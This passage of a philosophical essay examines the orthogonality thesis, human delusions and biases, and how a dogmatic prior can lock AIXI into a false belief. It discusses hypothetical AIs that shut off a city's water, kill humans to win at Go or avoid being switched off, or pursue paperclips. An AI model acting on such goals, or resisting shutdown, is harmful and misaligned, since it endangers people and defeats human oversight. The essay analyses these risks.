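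Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from wanting to act on it. That is true, but Railton's suggestion is about how minds learn, so a distinction between two concepts can't refute it. Dung thinks an opponent of orthogonality would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He doubts that it does, because engineers can train a system to maximise more or less any reward they choose, such as a video game score. But he leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce a system that solves a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only some rewards could, this would indirectly limit the goals a superintelligence might have.

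### Does consistency lead to ethics?

Followers of Immanuel Kant try to derive morality from what it takes to be a consistent agent. Christine Korsgaard argues, in outline, that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own capacity to choose, and cannot consistently treat the same capacity as worthless in other people. If this is right, and a superintelligence must be a coherent agent, consistency would commit it to respecting us.

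Petersen considers this highly controversial, and cites Allan Gibbard's counterexample of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. A paperclip maximiser raises a similar difficulty, because it values its own capacity to choose only as a means of making paperclips. It can consistently value our capacity to choose very little, since we would make very few paperclips.

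Petersen's own argument starts from how hard it is to specify a goal exactly. A machine that set out to maximise paperclips would have to decide whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, and paperclips so flimsy that they would snap when used. It would also have to decide whether something is still a paperclip if nobody could ever use it, because the machine is turning all the people and paper into more paperclips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less of a threat. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, and human values are also too complex to write out in code. Petersen concludes that a superintelligence with a complex goal would have to learn what its final goal is.

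But it isn't obvious that anything can learn a final goal. A machine can learn that mining ore is worthwhile by checking whether it leads to more paperclips. To learn that paperclips are worthwhile, it would need some further standard, and that standard would seem to be its real final goal. Without such a standard, it would be changing its goal arbitrarily. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, and *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) again presents it as a problem for any attempt to have AI learn human values.

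Even so, people seem to acquire better final goals. Scrooge comes to care more about good cheer than money, and most readers think he has improved. One could say he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, but happiness is such a vague goal that working out what it consists of is hard to separate from choosing a new goal.

Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard. The machine tries to make its beliefs, plans and possible interpretations of its goal fit together, and can revise any of them. For example, if it comes to believe that a certain material doesn't exist, it can't coherently keep the goal of making paperclips from that material. Petersen thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning about goals but too formal to be a goal itself.

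He then argues that a coherent agent must have goals that fit together over time. An agent relies on its future selves to carry out a settled plan, which is why Hortense's plans fail. If a future self has fundamentally different final goals, it begins to look like another agent. Petersen believes that coherence reasoning, together with certain beliefs that any superintelligence would have, is enough for ethical behaviour. He takes this as a reason to think an ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows, and describes himself as playing devil's advocate.

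The early steps are persuasive. A machine with a vague goal has to interpret it, and its beliefs will affect the interpretation. But coherence can make the goal more precise without making the machine care more about others. The machine might use manufacturers' catalogues to decide what counts as a paperclip, and then fill the galaxy with paperclips that match. Its future selves would cooperate because they would share its final goal. Strangers don't share that goal, so the same reason for cooperating doesn't automatically apply to them. A coherent agent would need some further reason to care about strangers, and the claim that it has one is the hardest part of the argument to defend.

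### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use the idea of reflecting on goals to challenge a standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. One premise of the argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, the kind people have but more of it, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of achieving a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

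They try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can think about their goals and change them. Someone raised to count grains of sand could decide that it was a waste of her life. A mind far more intelligent than ours should be able to do this too.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is harder to explain how the AI would get out of control. A chess program can play better than any human without knowing there is a world outside the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could win by interfering with its opponent. This means stepping outside the problem its makers gave it. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a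 general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may sacrifice a battle to win the war. They regard the ability to take this wider view as part of general intelligence, and ask why a machine with it would never question its own goal.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary program that is far better at Go than AlphaGo. People who worry about AI risk expect such a program to conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances of winning. They don't expect it to conclude that it should avoid stabbing humans because stabbing causes pain, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first conclusion but not the others.

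It seems less arbitrary if we ask whether each thought helps the program to win. Realising that it can't win while switched off does. Knowing that stabbing causes pain can also help, by letting it predict what its opponent will do. But concluding that it should avoid causing pain doesn't help it to win. A program that cares only about winning therefore has a reason to take a wider view of its situation, but that isn't a reason to give up winning as its goal.

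Müller and Cannon also consider the defence that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. They object that nobody who makes the AI risk argument has stated or justified this assumption. They add that people who accepted it couldn't discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man. He says he argues about ethics almost every day, although he is very sceptical about moral realism.

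### Häggström's four cases

In his main reply, Häggström considers four ways, taken from Müller and Cannon, in which a superintelligence might fail to act on a better goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect but not do so, reflect and keep the goals it has, or change its goals and then not act on the new ones.

Häggström rejects the idea that a superintelligence might be unable to reflect on its goals, because people can do this and a superintelligence is supposed to have our abilities. This argument is a little hasty, since Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves room for blind spots, and a mind's own goals could be one of them. Häggström also dismisses the idea that a superintelligence might change its goals without acting on the new ones, because in AI theory, he says, a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

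Whether a superintelligence would choose to reflect is less clear. People seem to benefit from reflecting on their lives, and they do it more than other animals, so a superintelligence might do it more still. Häggström leaves this open and thinks it may depend on the machine's design.

His reply depends mostly on the case in which the machine reflects on its goal and keeps it, where he uses the same reasoning as in the Gandhi example. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems can judge "better" only by how many paperclips result, so it nearly always keeps its goal.

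Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the maximiser, and every paperclip it finds, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

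He deals with the Go program in a similar way. The program can consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, and killing humans doesn't affect that number, the claim is false, and a more intelligent program would be less likely to believe it, as with any other false claim. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the program can agree that the claim is true and not care, because its goal is to win at Go.

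The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would all along have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, rather than simply maximising paperclips. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of the simple kind. He also accepted that if all the premises of the argument from moral truth are correct, they defeat most of his reasoning.

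Häggström explains well how a mind could reflect on a strange goal and keep it, if it judges every possible change by that goal. He doesn't show that all superintelligences would work this way, and it isn't obvious that people do. He suggests that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Both ideas are speculative, and Dung also allows that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI but not in humans.

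Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström imagines a mind's goal moving through the space of possible goals as the mind reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but would always settle on the morally right goal if the argument from moral truth succeeds. There might instead be a limited number of places where it could settle, in which case designers would need to find out which are good and start the machine with a goal that would lead to one of them.

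### Broader definitions of rationality

Some philosophers define intelligence or rationality so that it includes having reasonable ends. By their definition, a paperclip maximiser isn't intelligent, however much it can do. Arbital calls these "thick" definitions and replies that they leave the agent's power unchanged. An agent that can build Dyson spheres, huge structures that collect a star's energy, is just as dangerous whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Saying that it doesn't "truly understand" what is right makes no practical difference either, if it can predict very accurately what people will say and think about right and wrong.

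The reply works as a point about danger, but it leaves open that the maximiser could be irrational in the broader sense, or insane if we use the word that way. Arbital allows for this, since it denies that orthogonality implies moral relativism. It may be objectively true that caring about living beings is more justified than caring about paperclips. The maximiser doesn't base its decisions on what is justified, so its success wouldn't be evidence against that truth. Someone who believes in the rationality of ends can therefore accept everything Arbital claims about what the machine could do and still call its goal mad. They can likewise accept that Agent A planned perfectly well when it shut off the city's water and still call its goal mad.

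The reply also assumes that an agent with such a goal could build the Dyson spheres. The claim that a mind with a worthless goal would be a worse engineer is a prediction about its abilities, and Arbital treats it as a separate objection. Redefining intelligence can't confirm or refute that prediction. Railton's suggestion that moral and other learning have a common basis could support it, but testing it would take evidence about how minds learn.

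## Delusion and bias in intelligent people

Studies of people show which kinds of madness can exist alongside good reasoning, though they can't settle what a superintelligence would be like. Some people hold one absurd belief and think normally about almost everything else. Intelligent people are about as prone to some common biases as anyone else. Some people seem to know what others consider wrong but care very little about it.

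### Delusions about a single subject

A person with the Capgras delusion believes that an identical or nearly identical impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a partner or relative. The delusion is rare, and most medical reports of it describe a single patient, according to *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*. Some patients have brain damage and others have a psychiatric disorder. When the delusion follows brain damage in someone without schizophrenia, *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* finds "a remarkable degree of normality outside the delusion's narrow domain". These patients see normally and can tell that the supposed impostor looks like their husband or wife.

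Delusional disorder can be similarly limited. People with this diagnosis have one or more lasting delusions, often about persecution or a partner's infidelity, but otherwise function fairly normally. Some have erotomania, the delusion that someone, usually a stranger, is in love with them. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) describes a woman who believed that a man loved her and intended to propose. She still believed that he loved her after he told her by phone that he didn't and that he hardly remembered her.

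They also describe a young woman with the Cotard delusion, who believed that she was dead. She accepted that dead people don't usually move and talk, and that she was moving and talking. She understood the evidence against her belief, but it didn't change her mind.

Some delusions have little influence on what people do. One man claimed that the hospital nurses wanted to poison him, but ate the food they gave him. Philosophers call this "double bookkeeping", and some doubt that such people really believe what they say. Other people have moved to a new city, abandoned their studies or stopped contacting their families because of a delusion. Agent B, which shut off a city's water because it thought the water was poisoned, is more like these people than like the man in the hospital.

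Capgras patients have a delusion about one subject, but most of their thinking is intact. This is a problem for Loosemore's argument that a machine that ignored overwhelming evidence about one thing would probably ignore it elsewhere too, and so could never have become superintelligent. But the patients with brain damage had usually learned to speak, work and reason before the injury. They show that a capable mind can acquire a delusion. It is harder to explain how a mind could become capable while ignoring evidence all along.

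### Two-factor theory

A leading explanation of delusions like Capgras is that two separate things have gone wrong. The first is an abnormal experience. When people see a familiar face, they normally recognise it, and their bodies also respond automatically, for example with a slight change in how well their skin conducts electricity. Some people who can no longer recognise faces after brain damage still show this skin response to familiar ones. People with the Capgras delusion have the opposite problem. They recognise familiar faces, but their bodies respond no more strongly to them than to strangers' faces.

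Suppose a man's wife walks into the room. She looks right but doesn't feel familiar, and it occurs to him that she might be an impostor. The abnormal experience explains why he has this thought rather than some other one, but not why he believes it. *Can delusions be understood linguistically?* points out that people with tinnitus or phantom limbs have equally compelling experiences, yet easily reject bizarre explanations for them.

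The theory therefore adds a second factor, a fault in how the person evaluates beliefs. Most people would dismiss the thought about the impostor as absurd given everything else they know. The man with the delusion either accepts it too easily or can't give it up afterwards. *Understanding understanding in psychiatry* describes a version in which people believe whatever their perceptual systems present unless they make the effort to reject it. Damage to part of the right prefrontal cortex, which helps control attention, may leave a patient unable to make that effort.

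The main evidence for a second factor comes from people with damage to another area, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Like Capgras patients, they show no stronger bodily response to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, so they probably have a similar experience. But they don't develop the delusion, which suggests that the experience alone isn't enough to cause it. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since two groups with the same bodily response may not feel the same thing.

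Supporters of the theory disagree about what the second fault is, and an example with invented numbers helps show why. Suppose the man would ordinarily put the chance that his wife is an impostor at one in a million. There is a 90% chance that she will feel unfamiliar if she is an impostor, but only a one in a thousand chance if she is his wife. The feeling is therefore 900 times as likely if she is an impostor. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in response to evidence, multiplies the original odds by 900. This raises the chance of an impostor to only about one in 1,100, so he should conclude that something is wrong with him.

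The psychologist Ryan McKay thinks that people with delusions give too much weight to how well an idea explains their experience and too little to how improbable it was beforehand. If the man ignored that improbability entirely, he would become more than 99% sure that his wife was an impostor. Max Coltheart and his colleagues argue that the step from the experience to the belief can be rational by Bayes' rule if the idea was not too improbable to begin with. If its initial probability was one in a hundred, for example, the man would rationally become about 90% sure. They think the mistake is keeping the belief when evidence against it arrives. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* reports McKay's objection that it would be odd for someone to be able to learn from the abnormal experience but not from later evidence.

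Other researchers think one factor is enough. The philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett argues that this should be the default view, although *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, which she co-wrote, says the two-factor theory is probably the current orthodoxy. Prediction-error theories, which mainly concern schizophrenia, also attribute delusions to a single underlying fault. A prediction error is a mismatch between what the brain expects and what it receives. In one experiment that Bortolotti and Miyazono discuss, people learned to predict which foods would cause allergic reactions while a scanner recorded their brain activity. In healthy people, part of the right prefrontal cortex was much more active after incorrect predictions than after correct ones. In people with delusions, the difference was smaller, as if correct predictions surprised them too.

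Ordinary events that seem surprising also seem to need an explanation. Someone might notice the colours of the doors along a street and conclude that the pattern is a secret message. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* argues that this account doesn't really conflict with two-factor theory, because the two describe delusions at different levels. On either account, a specific fault in handling evidence can cause a delusion, even in an intelligent person.

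### The beads task

A test unrelated to a person's delusion might also detect a fault in how they evaluate evidence. *Rationale and protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis on reduced data gathering in people with delusions* describes the usual test, the beads task. It uses two jars of beads, for example one with 85 black and 15 red, and the other with 15 black and 85 red. The experimenter chooses a jar out of sight and shows the participant beads from it one at a time. The participant says which jar it is once they are certain. Researchers count how many beads the participant sees before deciding, and classify a decision after one or two beads as "jumping to conclusions".

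*Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* summarises a meta-analysis in which people with psychosis asked for fewer beads before deciding than healthy people did, and more of them jumped to conclusions. Among people with psychosis, those with delusions also asked for fewer beads than those without. The second comparison is more informative about delusions. Psychosis often impairs memory and concentration, so patients might decide sooner than healthy people because of lower general cognitive ability. Comparing patients with other patients reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since those with delusions might still be more impaired in general. Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues (2026), in *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, say it is still unclear whether the various reasoning biases in psychosis have common underlying causes.

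Jumping to conclusions isn't always bad reasoning. If the first two beads drawn from a jar with an 85:15 ratio are both black, the chance that it is the mostly black jar is about 97%. Someone who decides at that point is hasty only because the experimenter asked for certainty. In a harder version with a 60:40 ratio, two black beads raise the chance to only about 69%.

Many people with psychosis don't jump to conclusions. In *The relationship between jumping to conclusions and social cognition in first-episode psychosis*, about 30% of 121 people did so with the 85:15 jars, 14% with the 60:40 jars, and about 16% with a 60:40 version that had emotional content. So and Kwok (2015), in *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions*, tested 28 patients with delusions and two groups of non-patients, one prone to delusion-like ideas and one not. The patients decided soonest, but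 the delusion-prone group decided no sooner than the other non-patients and was less likely to jump to conclusions on the easier task.

The quality of the experiments is another concern. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making in the 'Beads Task'* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies, only three of which clearly reported the test conditions. If researchers test patients on a hospital ward and healthy volunteers in a laboratory, the patients might stop early because they want to leave. Hasty decisions may contribute to some delusions, but the evidence doesn't support treating them as the second factor in every case.

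### Intelligence and ordinary bias

Most irrational beliefs and decisions don't involve delusion. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has long argued that intelligence tests don't measure much of what makes a person rational. Some of his evidence comes from studies with Richard West on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of one's own side. They found that cognitive ability had very little or no relation to this bias among university students. Students differ less in ability than the general population does, which makes a relation harder to detect, but one might still have expected more intelligent students to be noticeably less biased.

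Higher cognitive ability does seem to help with some other biases. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested 404 people on six biases by giving different groups different versions of similar questions. Anchoring bias, for example, is the tendency for a number someone has just seen to influence their estimate of something else. The average estimate was about 190 among people who saw one version of the anchoring question and about 845 among those who saw the other. People with higher cognitive ability showed smaller differences between versions for anchoring bias, outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable).

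Ability made no clear difference to the other three biases. People with higher scores were about as likely as others to credit themselves for success and blame circumstances for failure, to let one good quality influence their whole view of a person, and to commit the conjunction fallacy, which is to think that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. Stanovich and West had earlier found that ability was related to outcome bias and belief bias but not to anchoring or the conjunction fallacy, so the two sets of results agree except on anchoring.

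Most people think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Researchers measure it by describing a bias and asking people to rate how much they and the average person show it. In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues did this with 661 Americans and 14 biases. About 85% fairly consistently rated themselves less biased than the average American, and only one person clearly rated themselves more biased.

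West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich found in 2012 that intelligence didn't protect people from this blind spot, and that people with higher cognitive ability had slightly larger ones. Their belief that they were less biased than others wasn't simply accurate, because neither their ability nor the size of their blind spot was generally related to their scores on tests of the biases themselves. One weakness of the study was that participants reported their own scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, and may have misremembered or exaggerated them.

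Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Scopelliti and colleagues found no significant correlation between the size of people's blind spots and their self-reported verbal SAT scores (0.10), and a small negative one with maths scores (−0.13). People who did better on a 12-question test of resisting tempting wrong answers also had smaller blind spots (−0.23). Mandel and colleagues measured ability directly with short reasoning tests, and found that people with higher ability had larger blind spots, with a correlation of 0.20 in each of two experiments (653 and 404 people). The first experiment used the same 14 biases as Scopelliti and colleagues, so the choice of biases doesn't explain the disagreement.

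Even if 0.20 is the right figure, differences in ability account for only about 4% of the variation in blind spots. It is safer to conclude that intelligence doesn't reliably make people aware of their own biases than to say it makes people blind to them, which would be an exaggeration.

The blind spot may also come partly from how researchers ask about it. When an experimenter tells participants that psychologists have found a bias in most people, participants have good reason to accept that the average person has it, but less reason to conclude that they have it themselves. If this is what happens, people should mostly agree that others are biased but differ more in how they rate themselves. Mandel and colleagues found this pattern in both of their experiments, and consider this explanation better supported than the others they tested. But the blind spot also has effects outside the questionnaire.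 Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with larger blind spots paid less attention to advice and benefited less from training meant to reduce bias.

### Psychopathy

Agent A, which closed the valves because it wanted the city empty, had no false beliefs. The nearest human comparison is psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation, and a lack of guilt and empathy. Psychopathy doesn't require delusion, and people with it may know what others consider wrong. *Rational, emotional, or both?* discusses the possibility that they can tell right from wrong but aren't motivated enough to act on that knowledge.

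Some of the evidence comes from dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. In studies of this kind, such as *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, people with strong psychopathic traits are more likely to say that they would sacrifice the one person, but no more likely to judge that doing so is right. However, earlier studies of psychopathy and moral dilemmas had conflicting results.

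In another kind of test, people sort wrongs into moral ones, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as breaking a dress code. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses a version by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, who told participants that half the items belonged in each group. People with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse, but people with more of the emotional features of psychopathy did do worse. Differences in intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in performance. Intelligent people may therefore be able to work out how others use the word "moral" without sharing their moral concern.

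But a lack of concern may also limit what people understand. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that people with strong psychopathic traits differed from others in their judgements about causing emotional distress. One theory is that people who don't respond emotionally to others' distress have trouble learning that they should avoid causing it. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some participants whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others in both their own standards and their understanding of society's.

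This gives some support to Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other learning have a common basis, but only where the learning is about morality. It isn't evidence that a person without empathy would be worse at chemistry. Psychopathy also often involves impulsive behaviour and poor self-control, so it isn't a pure case of harmful goals combined with good planning. A superintelligence like Agent A wouldn't need to have those problems.

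### The M'Naghten test

English law decides when insanity excuses a crime partly by separating what a person believed from what they wanted. Its test comes from the House of Lords' *M'Naghten's Case* of 1843. Daniel M'Naghten had shot and killed Edward Drummond. Medical witnesses testified that a person of otherwise sound mind could have a delusion, and that M'Naghten's had left him unable to control himself. The jury found him not guilty on the ground of insanity, and the House of Lords debated the verdict and asked the judges to explain the law.

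The judges answered that everyone is presumed sane until proved otherwise. To be excused, the accused must have had a "defect of reason, from disease of the mind" that prevented him, at the time of the act, from knowing what he was doing or from knowing that it was wrong. A man who attacks a person he believes is a scarecrow doesn't know what he is doing. Someone who knows that he is killing a person may still not know that it is wrong.

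The judges also considered people who have a delusion about one subject but are otherwise sane. They said the law should treat such a person as if the delusion were true. If a man kills someone in what he thinks is self-defence, because he falsely believes that person is trying to kill him, he should go free. But a man who kills in revenge, falsely believing that the victim ruined his reputation and fortune, should be punished, because the killing would be a crime even if his belief were true.

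If the four agents that shut off the city's water were people, this rule would treat A and B differently. B would have a strong defence, because closing the valves would have been justified if the water were poisoned, as B believes. A would have no defence, however bizarre its goal may seem, because it knows that the water is clean, what closing the valves will do, and how people will judge it. In *R v Keal* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that a defendant who relies on not knowing that his act was wrong must have known neither that it was against the law nor that ordinary people would consider it wrong.

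The test is less useful for Agent C, which knows that the water is clean and wants people safe but closes the valves anyway. In *R v Keal*, the defence argued that someone can't really know he is doing wrong unless he has a choice about it. The court rejected this argument and so kept loss of control out of the test. *Readjusting the boundaries*, an article in the legal magazine *Counsel*, notes that critics find the distinction between impaired reasoning and impaired control illogical. The law is meant to decide who deserves punishment, so it doesn't need to classify every way a mind can fail. But it shows that the distinction between a false belief and a bad motive is familiar and workable outside philosophy.

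### What carries over to an artificial mind

Research on delusions suggests that coming up with an explanation and checking it can be separate processes. The same could be true of an artificial mind. If one process proposed beliefs and another rejected the implausible ones, the second could fail while the first worked well, and the mind might still be excellent at tasks that didn't depend on the faulty check. A superintelligence might not work this way, or it might have several independent checks where a person has one.

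The particular causes of human delusions are much less likely to carry over to an artificial mind, which has no prefrontal cortex to injure and no skin response to familiar faces that it could lose. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* describes theories in which a disturbance in dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, makes unimportant things seem significant. A machine could have a fault with a similar effect, but we can't infer how likely that is from the human cases.

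Many ordinary biases also depend on human motives. People take credit for their successes partly because they want to think well of themselves, and they go along with a crowd partly to avoid conflict. A mind without these motives would have less reason to make the same mistakes, although its makers might give it similar motives by accident. Other errors may come from limits on memory, attention and time. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they often use rules of thumb when a full calculation would take too much work. A machine with far more memory could avoid some of these errors, but any real machine would still have to stop calculating at some point.

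Scopelliti and colleagues attribute the bias blind spot partly to people looking inward for signs of bias and finding none, because introspection doesn't reveal most of the processes that produce their judgements. An artificial mind that couldn't observe its own workings would have the same difficulty. Unlike a person, though, it might be able to keep a complete record of its calculations, or run the same problem many times with small changes to see what affects its answer.

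The correlations between intelligence and bias in humans can't reliably be extended to a superintelligence. These studies compare people with one another, and even the largest differences in human ability are small compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence, by definition. A bias that is equally common among more and less able people might persist at any level of intelligence, or it might disappear in a mind that could check every judgement against the rules of probability.

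## False beliefs that no evidence removes

People with the Capgras delusion seem to have a fault in how they weigh evidence. A mind without this fault could also hold a false belief forever. Bayes' rule determines how an agent should revise its probabilities, but not which probabilities it should start with. An agent with a bad enough prior can apply the rule correctly every time and never discover that its belief is false.

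### Beliefs that start at zero

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the new evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the overall probability of that evidence. If the prior is zero, the result is zero whatever the evidence.

Agent B, which shut off a city's water because it thought the water was poisoned, could have started by giving zero probability to the water being clean. Suppose it gave 99.9% to an ordinary poison that tests always detect and 0.1% to an exotic poison that they never detect. If a test finds nothing, that rules out the ordinary poison, and Bayes' rule moves all of B's belief to the exotic one. B has made no mistake in its calculations, and later clean tests won't change its belief because it expects them.

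Now suppose B had started with a one-in-a-million belief in clean water. More tests wouldn't help, because clean water and the exotic poison would give the same results. But if the exotic poison makes half the people who drink it ill, each person who drinks the water and stays healthy doubles the odds in favour of clean water. Those odds start at about 1 to 1,000. Ten healthy drinkers make them roughly even, and twenty raise them to about 1,000 to 1. If B's belief in clean water had started at zero, even a million healthy drinkers would not have changed it.

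The obvious fix is to give every hypothesis at least some probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a supporting theorem from 1962 by Blackwell and Dubins. If an agent gives a positive probability to every hypothesis on a list, and the truth is on the list, its predictions will almost certainly become accurate in the end. The list can be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered. However, an agent that rules nothing out can still be wrong forever about what would happen if it acted differently.

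### AIXI

The clearest example involves AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, including the rewards each would give for each course of action. It gives each environment a nonzero prior probability, which halves with every additional bit in the shortest program that describes that environment.

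After every observation, AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then calculates how much reward each possible policy would bring in each environment, averages each policy's results using its current probabilities, and takes the first action of the policy with the highest average. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) equivalently defines AIXI as the optimal policy in a "mixture environment", the weighted average of all the environments AIXI considers.

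*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence, although its calculation would never finish. If a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, as most experts believe, the real world is among the environments that AIXI considers. Its method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes on average across those environments. AIXI gives none of them a prior probability of zero, never miscalculates and never runs out of time, so any lasting false belief it has must have another cause.

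### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the choice of prior alone can give AIXI a false belief that no evidence removes. Their "dogmatic prior" makes the agent follow an arbitrary policy because it expects a bad outcome if it does anything else.

The construction starts with any policy π that a computer program could carry out and any ordinary prior that gives every environment some weight, then adds a punishing world. As long as the agent follows π, this world behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. The first time the agent deviates from π, its reward drops to zero and stays there forever, which Leike and Hutter call "going to hell".

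The new prior gives the punishing world a weight of ½ and multiplies all the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. The total is less than 1, but only the proportions matter. The agent therefore assigns a probability of 1/(1 + ε) to the punishing world and divides the remaining ε/(1 + ε) among the ordinary possibilities, none of which has a probability of zero.

Suppose that ε is 0.01 and that no such punishment really exists. The agent starts out about 99% sure of the punishing world. It follows π, and the punishing world gives every observation it makes the same probability as the ordinary prior does. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the odds between them unchanged, and the agent is still about 99% sure after a million steps.

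Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the value of a policy is the average reward the agent expects from it, with later rewards counting for less. If π is worth 0.02, the agent compares its options like this:

| | If the punishing world is real | If it is not | The agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 0.9901 | about 0.0099 | |
| Keep following π | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Do anything else | 0 | at most 1 | at most about 0.0099 |

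The agent follows π because π has twice the expected value of the best possible alternative. Some other policy may in fact earn nearly 1, about fifty times as much, but the agent will never try it. Leike and Hutter prove more generally that the agent never departs from π as long as it expects π to bring more than ε. If that expectation falls close enough to zero, the agent has little to lose and may try something else.

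*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a version of the proof that shows more clearly how much this agent can learn. Every ordinary world has a punishing twin that is identical except for what happens after a departure from π. The prior gives 99% of each pair's weight to the twin and 1% to the original. Evidence for a world with a certain chemistry or history supports its twin equally. The agent can therefore learn chemistry and history as well as any other agent following π, while its belief in punishment stays the same.

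This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins' theorem, which concerns predictions of what the agent will actually observe. Those predictions do become accurate, as the agent learns how much reward π brings and what it will observe while following π. Only its beliefs about actions it never takes remain false, and it receives no observations that could correct them.

The resulting behaviour can look senseless. Leike and Hutter imagine a task in which an agent guesses each bit in a sequence and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Suppose a policy gets every third bit right and the others wrong. With the dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI follows it and averages a reward of one third per guess, although random guessing would average about a half. Since AIXI comes to predict its own rewards, it should also come to expect most of its wrong guesses to be wrong. Each bit is either 0 or 1,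 so in those cases it would know the right answer and still give the other one. It would look like Agent C, whose plans don't follow from its beliefs, but its choice makes sense given its belief that departing from the policy would be punished.

### A capable agent with one delusion

The theorem covers every policy that a program could carry out, good or bad. Suppose that π outperforms people at almost everything, including running a city's water supply, but never opens one particular valve. The valve leads to a clean reservoir and there is no good reason to keep it shut, yet in a drought π lets the taps run dry rather than open it.

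Leike and Hutter's theorem implies that an agent like this could exist, though they don't discuss one. They show that a suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly as well as the policy π in every environment. If π is superhuman, AIXI with this prior would be too, yet it would refuse to touch a harmless valve because it was convinced that it would lose everything if it did.

This agent expects to be punished for any departure from π, though the harm this does is obvious only at the valve. The same reasoning works if the punishing world punishes only opening the valve. As long as the valve stays shut, the agent's belief in punishment stays at about 99%, and it values opening the valve at no more than about 0.0099. Otherwise it can plan, experiment and change its mind freely.

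The agent's belief fits the core sense of delusion, although one could object that the agent never faces contrary evidence because it never opens the valve. It may still meet plenty of evidence that would persuade anyone else. Engineers can show it the pipes, explain that the valve is harmless and open identical valves in front of it. These demonstrations don't change its belief, because the agent would expect to see and hear the same things in the punishing world, which differs from the ordinary one only after the agent itself opens the valve. If the agent did open the valve and then received any reward at all, its belief in punishment would drop to zero.

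The example also answers part of Loosemore's argument that a machine with such a fixed error could never have become superintelligent. An agent with a dogmatic prior can start with its delusion and still learn everything else, because it ignores no evidence and applies the same rule to the engineers' demonstrations as to everything else it sees.

But the example doesn't show that an observer could recognise the delusion from the agent's behaviour, because an agent that simply wanted the valve shut would behave the same way.

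### Dogma and the measurement of intelligence

Leike and Hutter's result is also a problem for Legg and Hutter's earlier definition of intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score weights an agent's performance in each environment by a prior, and AIXI gets the highest possible score when it uses the same prior as the examiner.

AIXI can score very badly when it is judged by a different prior from the one it uses. For example, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that scores close to the minimum by some ordinary prior, even though AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible by its own prior.

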